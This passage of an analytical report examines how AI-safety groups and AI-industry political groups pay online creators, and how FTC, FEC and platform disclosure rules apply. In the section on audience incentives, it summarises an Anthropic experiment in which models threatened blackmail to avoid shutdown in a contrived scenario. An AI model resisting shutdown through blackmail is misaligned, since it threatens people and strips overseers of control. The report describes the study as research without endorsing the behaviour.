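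There is little evidence that funders use the formula. One commenter expected it to be a useful comparison for some applications to the EA Infrastructure Fund, a grantmaker in the effective altruism movement. Abramovitch wrote that the post should not cause large shifts in what gets funded. Nothing suggests that FLI uses the formula, so it is poor evidence of the incentives accelerator grantees face.

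### Hank Green and SciShow

Hank Green is the best-known example of a creator who took money from one of these groups and kept his own opinion. The SciShow episode that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million views. Green told The Inquirer that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", but added that he is a very optimistic person and takes all the views seriously. He said he wants to expose his audience to a range of opinion, and pointed to unsponsored interviews on his personal channel with critics of AI companies' hype, with Bernie Sanders, and with a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

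Jason, the blogger at fromjason.xyz, is unconvinced. He complains that Green promoted the book in an hour-long video, then made another whose argument resembles what Sam Altman and other technology executives have told Congress. But the hour-long video is probably the interview that Green mentions, and if so, nobody paid him for it. Green seems to have become interested in the subject on his own before a sponsor found him.

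Green's independence is weak evidence about smaller creators, because he was famous long before ControlAI sponsored him and losing one sponsor would hardly hurt him. Petr Lebedev runs a much smaller channel and has received $155,000 from FLI and BlueDot combined. There is no sign that the money has changed what he believes, but a creator in his position has far more to lose by annoying a funder.

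Even an independent creator may make a video that is not independent. Green's evidence of balance is the interviews on his other channel, which someone who watched only the SciShow episode would not have seen. To judge whether the sponsorship affected the episode, it would help to know whether ControlAI saw it in advance and whether the script included Green's doubts.

The Inquirer gives some broader counter-evidence. Some creators who have worked with AI safety groups mostly post about other topics, so they presumably rely on these funders less than a channel devoted to AI risk does. Some of the videos also explain how researchers measure AI's progress, or show existing systems behaving in unexpected ways, rather than discussing the direst forecasts.

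### What audiences reward

Drew Spartz made the title of one of his videos more frightening without any funder asking him to. The video was about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Spartz changed "blackmail" to "murder" in the title, based on a detail buried in Anthropic's paper.

A title can't give enough context for the experiment. Huxiu describes how Anthropic's researchers put models in charge of a fictional company's email and closed off nearly every legitimate way to avoid shutdown. Two of the 16 models, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, then used blackmail in 96% of runs. The rate was zero for every model when the researchers removed both the threat of shutdown and the conflict over goals, and Anthropic had not seen such behaviour in real use. The result still matters, but a viewer who remembers only the word "murder"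 will have a poor idea of what happened.

Spartz had good commercial reasons to make the change. In the comments on Abramovitch and Chen's post, he reported earning $4 to $7 from YouTube advertising per thousand views, depending on the video's length. At those rates, the video's 10 million views would earn $40,000 to $70,000, more than Lebedev's whole grant from FLI. Spartz has since moved from industry news towards stories, including some about how superhuman AI could take over the world, because storytelling evokes "the most primal caveman emotion".

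A grant could relieve some of the pressure to attract views by letting a creator pay the rent with a video that only 50,000 people watch. But paying creators according to views, as in the Manifund proposal for small creators, adds to that pressure.

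## Disclosure rules and the comparison with industry-funded media

US disclosure law mostly deals with paid opinions about products and candidates. Videos about AI risk usually promote neither, so what viewers learn about the funding depends largely on the platforms, the funders and the creators.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explains what it expects of paid creators in its *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023). The guides aren't law, but they show how the commission applies the general ban on deceptive advertising in section 5 of the FTC Act.

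An endorsement is a promotional message for a product that consumers are likely to take as the view of someone other than the advertiser. The endorser must disclose any "material connection", the FTC's term for a tie to the seller that could affect how the audience weighs the message and that the audience wouldn't expect. Money and free products count even if the advertiser asks for nothing in return, and so does the possibility of payment. The duty applies if a significant minority of the audience doesn't know about the connection.

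A clear disclosure is hard to miss and easy to understand. If a video makes its pitch in both sound and pictures, the disclosure should be in both. FTC staff advise, in answers to common questions, that a line in a YouTube description isn't enough on its own because many people never look at it. They also say a TikTok caption is very unlikely to be enough. Creators don't have to say how much they were paid. "Sponsored by" followed by a name is clearer than "Sponsored", and staff think creators should probably identify the sponsor when its identity is unclear and would matter to viewers.

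Most AI-risk videos probably fall outside the FTC's disclosure rules. FTC staff say the agency has no jurisdiction over political advertisements. A message counts as an endorsement only if it is advertising for a marketer, and FLI has no product to sell. The FTC Act also generally exempts genuine nonprofits, though not the creators they pay. Some doubt remains because the FTC's endorsement guides have no example of a charity paying a YouTuber to discuss a public question.

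The definitions also treat the two sides of the AI debate differently. A "product" can be a whole industry, so a paid post praising American AI could arguably be an endorsement, especially if an AI company paid for it, while a paid warning about the industry would not be. The closest example in the guides is an exterminator who buys fake negative reviews of his competitors. The FTC can treat those reviews as deceptive, but it doesn't call them endorsements.

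### The Federal Election Commission

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) requires disclaimers on political advertisements that someone pays to place or promote online. The FEC's *Commission updates regulations to address technological advances* (2024) explains that, under the rule in force since March 2024, promotion means paying a website or platform to make a message more prominent. Paying the creator doesn't count, so a political committee can pay creators to post to their own followers without a disclaimer. Axios' *FEC signals it will not regulate political social media influencers* (2023) reported that the draft rule would require a disclaimer only if an advertiser also paid the platform to boost the post.

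In 2022, John Fetterman's Senate campaign paid the reality television star Nicole "Snooki" Polizzi for a video mocking his opponent, and the video did not disclose the payment. Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that wants stricter campaign finance rules, cited the video in its *Petition for Rulemaking to Require Disclaimers on Paid Political Communications* (2025), which asked the FEC to require creators to name whoever pays them.

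The FEC originally justified the exemption in 2006 by saying that campaigns already report what they pay bloggers. Those reports are no longer much help, because campaigns usually pay agencies instead. The Biden and Harris campaign reported paying nearly $4 million to one influencer agency in 2024, and the agency doesn't appear to list the creators it hired.

The FEC has been unable to act on the petition because it has lacked a quorum for more than a year and a half. It needs four commissioners for most of its important work and has had only two. On 1 December 2026 a Senate committee sent two nominees to the full Senate (Greenwood, 2026, *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*). Even with a quorum, the commission would have a backlog of over 300 cases.

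A new rule would probably make little difference to the accelerator, since an explainer about losing control of AI doesn't normally tell people how to vote. It would matter more to super PACs that hire creators.

### What the platforms require

YouTube creators must press a paid promotion button if a video includes branded content, a sponsorship, an endorsement or another commercial relationship, according to YouTube's *Add branded content restrictions & disclosure labels*. YouTube then puts a label at the start of the video. An apparently older help page, *Add paid product placements, sponsorships & endorsements*, describes a ten-second message that tells viewers the video contains paid promotion but does not say who paid for it.

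In September 2026 YouTube announced that it would also detect undeclared deals and label those videos itself, according to PPC Land's *YouTube will label brand deals that creators fail to disclose*. This could catch a creator who forgets to declare an ordinary sponsor, but it seems less likely to detect a grant paid months before the release of a video that shows no product.

TikTok and Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, have their own labels for paid partnerships. As of 2025, TikTok also banned paid political content, including paid posts by creators, though it is unclear whether a video about AI risk would count as political. Meta's label could include the partner's name, but creators have marked Instagram posts as advertisements without saying who paid.

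FTC staff warn creators not to rely on a platform's disclosure tool alone. They hold the creator and the brand, not the platform, responsible for clear disclosure.

### A grant, a sponsored segment and a stipend

Suppose FLI gives a science YouTuber a grant for six videos about losing control of AI. The videos promote no product or candidate, so neither the FTC nor the FEC seems to require disclosure. YouTube's rule is harder to apply because its page *Watching videos with branded content, sponsorships & endorsements* defines a sponsorship as a company financing all or part of a video, and FLI is a charity. A careful creator would add YouTube's disclosure label anyway, but the label wouldn't name FLI. Only FLI's grant terms require the creator to name it.

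The reasoning behind the FTC's guides would still favour naming FLI. In one of their examples, a drug company chooses the subject of a study and pays much of the cost, but outside researchers design and run it. If the company cites the findings in an advertisement, it should disclose the funding, because readers might trust the results less if they knew about it. A viewer of the six videos has a similar reason to want to know about the grant, even if the creator had complete freedom.

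Disclosure can be much simpler for a sponsored segment. BlueDot paid Petr Lebedev to promote its courses, and a course is a service, so the guides' definition of an endorsement fits well. Lebedev would have to make the payment clear in each video. If the guides apply to BlueDot as an advertiser, it should tell him to do so and check that he does. The segment almost automatically names the payer, because viewers need to know whose course it is.

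Disclosure rules apply less clearly to ControlAI's sponsorship of SciShow, since a campaign against superintelligence isn't a product in the usual sense. YouTube's disclosure button covers sponsorships, but federal law probably doesn't require SciShow to name ControlAI. Any duty to name it would probably come from the contract.

The Frame Fellowship's stipend is the easiest payment to miss because it supports a creator rather than a particular video. A fellow who recommends nothing for sale probably doesn't have to disclose it under FTC rules, and could reasonably think that YouTube's sponsorship label doesn't apply. Yet many viewers would want to know about Frame's 60% quota for content on AI. A note on the creator's profile wouldn't reach most of them, which is why the FTC rejects profile-page disclosures for paid product endorsements.

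If a fellow recommends a course from an organisation that is also paying them, the payment would be a material connection. The fellow should disclose it in the video itself and name the organisation.

### FLI's own requirement

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) requires grantees to disclose its support "in a manner appropriate for their platform." This rule probably goes further than federal law, because it covers videos that promote no product and requires creators to name FLI as a funder. But it is weaker than the FTC's standard for ordinary advertising. A creator could reasonably believe that a mention at the bottom of a YouTube description was appropriate for the platform, although FTC staff wouldn't accept that for a paid product review.

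FLI could fix this with a sentence requiring grantees to name the institute on screen and aloud near the start of each video. It could also check that they comply, as the FTC expects advertisers to do, but FLI doesn't seem to have said whether it already checks.

Nobody seems to have published even a small comparison of the disclosure labels on FLI-funded videos. Lebedev disclosed his grant on Manifund, which informed potential donors but doesn't show what his viewers saw. For now, the main evidence that accelerator creators disclose their funding is that FLI told them to.

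### Build American AI

There is better evidence about the industry's side, partly because a marketing agency tried to recruit a journalist. Taylor Lorenz, who covers influencers and politics, reported in WIRED in May 2026 that the agency SM4 had invited her to join a campaign for Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of the super PAC Leading the Future. Several other creators confirmed similar approaches.

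Agencies offered deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video about the threat from Chinese AI, according to the WIRED excerpts in The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026). Build American AI supplied sample lines, including "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!" After starting with women who posted about family and lifestyle to left-leaning audiences, it wanted to add left-leaning political commentators.

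Two of the mothers who took part, one with 412,000 Instagram followers, marked their posts as advertisements but didn't say who was paying. Their followers knew that the praise for American AI was paid for, but not that the money came from a political group connected to AI investors. That seems worse than leaving out the name of a shampoo company, because viewers would have learned from the group's name why anyone was paying for the opinion.

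The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, says a Republican operative answered WIRED's request for comment on the left-leaning posts. It also calls OpenAI and Palantir funders of the network. OpenAI denies this and told WIRED that it had "not provided funding or any other support" to either group, according to Obsolete, a newsletter very critical of the company.

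OpenAI's denial may be literally true, but its leaders have close ties to the network. Greg Brockman, its president, gave Leading the Future $25 million, which OpenAI says he did in a personal capacity. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, helped set up the super PAC but says he has no part in its daily decisions. Obsolete also reports that Build American AI's director, Nathan Leamer, referred to OpenAI as a funder in a text to a journalist in June 2026. OpenAI again denied it. The text warrants further questions, but it doesn't establish that the company paid.

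The network has faced other accusations. The Midas Project, which campaigns on the conduct of AI companies, found that a contractor paid by Build American AI was using AI "journalists" to attack the industry's critics. Leading the Future replied that a vendor had used the platform without its knowledge and that it had ended the relationship. Lorenz and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project later linked Build American AI to two X accounts, "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer". The second pretended to oppose AI and posted violent rhetoric. If the link is real, the accounts were much closer to astroturfing than anything publicly known about the accelerator.

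### Urban Legend's campaigns and OpenAI's retreat

In November 2026, Model Republic, a Midas Project publication, reported that over 80 influencers on X had "likely" taken money to promote mostly pro-industry articles. It linked at least two dozen AI-related campaigns to Urban Legend, a right-wing influencer marketing firm.

The evidence comes from the links in the posts, many of which passed through the same tracking address before reaching an article. Some of the final web addresses listed Urban Legend as the traffic source. An archived agreement in the firm's code describes paying creators for clicks or other actions. One influencer who had shared over a hundred such links also invited her followers to sign up with the firm as paid influencers. Urban Legend declined to comment.

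This is strong evidence that the posts belonged to Urban Legend's system and fairly good evidence that the influencers earned money from them. It is weaker evidence of who the clients were. One post was labelled as an advertisement and mentioned Build American AI, but most had no sign of sponsorship. Many campaigns attacked OpenAI and Anthropic as "woke", so it would be wrong to describe all the campaigns as messages from AI companies. Three of the promoted articles expressed caution about AI or support for safety measures. The Midas Project's own campaigning is a reason to check its interpretation, though it has published the underlying data.

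OpenAI also courts creators under its own name. In August 2026 it hosted an invitation-only luxury retreat for them, and critics accused the guests of celebrating technology that could replace them, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Criticised for Attending OpenAI Luxury Retreat Amid AI Job Threat Concerns* (2026). Some guests saw the retreat as a chance to learn.

The FTC's rules fit this case better than any of the payments for AI-risk videos. OpenAI sells products, and FTC staff advise bloggers to disclose free travel and accommodation when they write about a company's product launch. A guest who praised ChatGPT after a free stay should therefore disclose the stay, while a creator who criticised ChatGPT after taking an FLI grant would probably have no such duty under federal law.

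### Comparing practice and money

| | Digital Media Accelerator | Build American AI's creator campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Payer named | FLI requires it but leaves wording and placement to the creator | Not in the two Instagram posts WIRED described; one X post mentioned the group |
| Script supplied | No evidence of one; FLI publishes priority topics | Sample lines and a briefing document |
| Donors public | FLI names its largest donor and publishes audited accounts | As a nonprofit, it need not name its donors; Leading the Future must report its own |
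| Money | $100,000 a month planned; one known grant of $35,000 | Offers of $5,000 per TikTok video; total unknown |

FLI plans to spend $1.2 million a year on the accelerator, far less than the roughly $140 million in contributions and commitments to Leading the Future. But the $140 million isn't an annual figure, and it has to cover election spending as well as media. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Leading the Future and its rival, Public First, together spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing one candidate in New York, Alex Bores.

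Public First, which favours tighter regulation, also has wealthy backers in the AI industry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million, and Anthropic has given millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of it is spent on elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and dark money groups, which spend on elections without naming their donors. That total includes Anthropic's money, so some of it paid for arguments that FLI's supporters might like.

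It would be fairer to compare the accelerator's spending with what Build American AI pays creators, but Build American AI's total isn't public. The few known prices don't suggest that the industry pays more. BlueDot paid Lebedev $40,000 a video, eight times the $5,000 offered for a TikTok video, although a long YouTube video takes much more work. The industry's side clearly has more money for politics, but nobody has shown that it also spends more on creators.

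### Does the industry's conduct excuse FLI's?

FLI's supporters are right that the two programmes differ. FLI advertises its grants and tells creators to disclose them, while Build American AI gave creators lines to use and its name did not appear in their posts. People who call both programmes astroturfing ignore this difference in what audiences could find out about the funding.

The comparison with industry-funded media answers only the charge that FLI hides its role. Critics also object that a rich funder chooses which creators can afford to cover AI, and that those creators may hope for more money. Those objections would be just as strong if Build American AI closed. The comparison also covers only known payments. Sabine Hossenfelder's account of an offer from an undisclosed client suggests that someone may also be secretly paying for warnings about AI, though nothing connects that offer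 to FLI.

FLI is asking the public to trust it more than the companies it criticises, so being more open than Build American AI is a low standard. FLI already publishes the recipients, amounts and purposes of many grants to institutions. If it did the same for the accelerator, viewers and reporters could check creators' disclosures. Some creators might dislike having their grants listed, but they have already agreed to disclose FLI's support.
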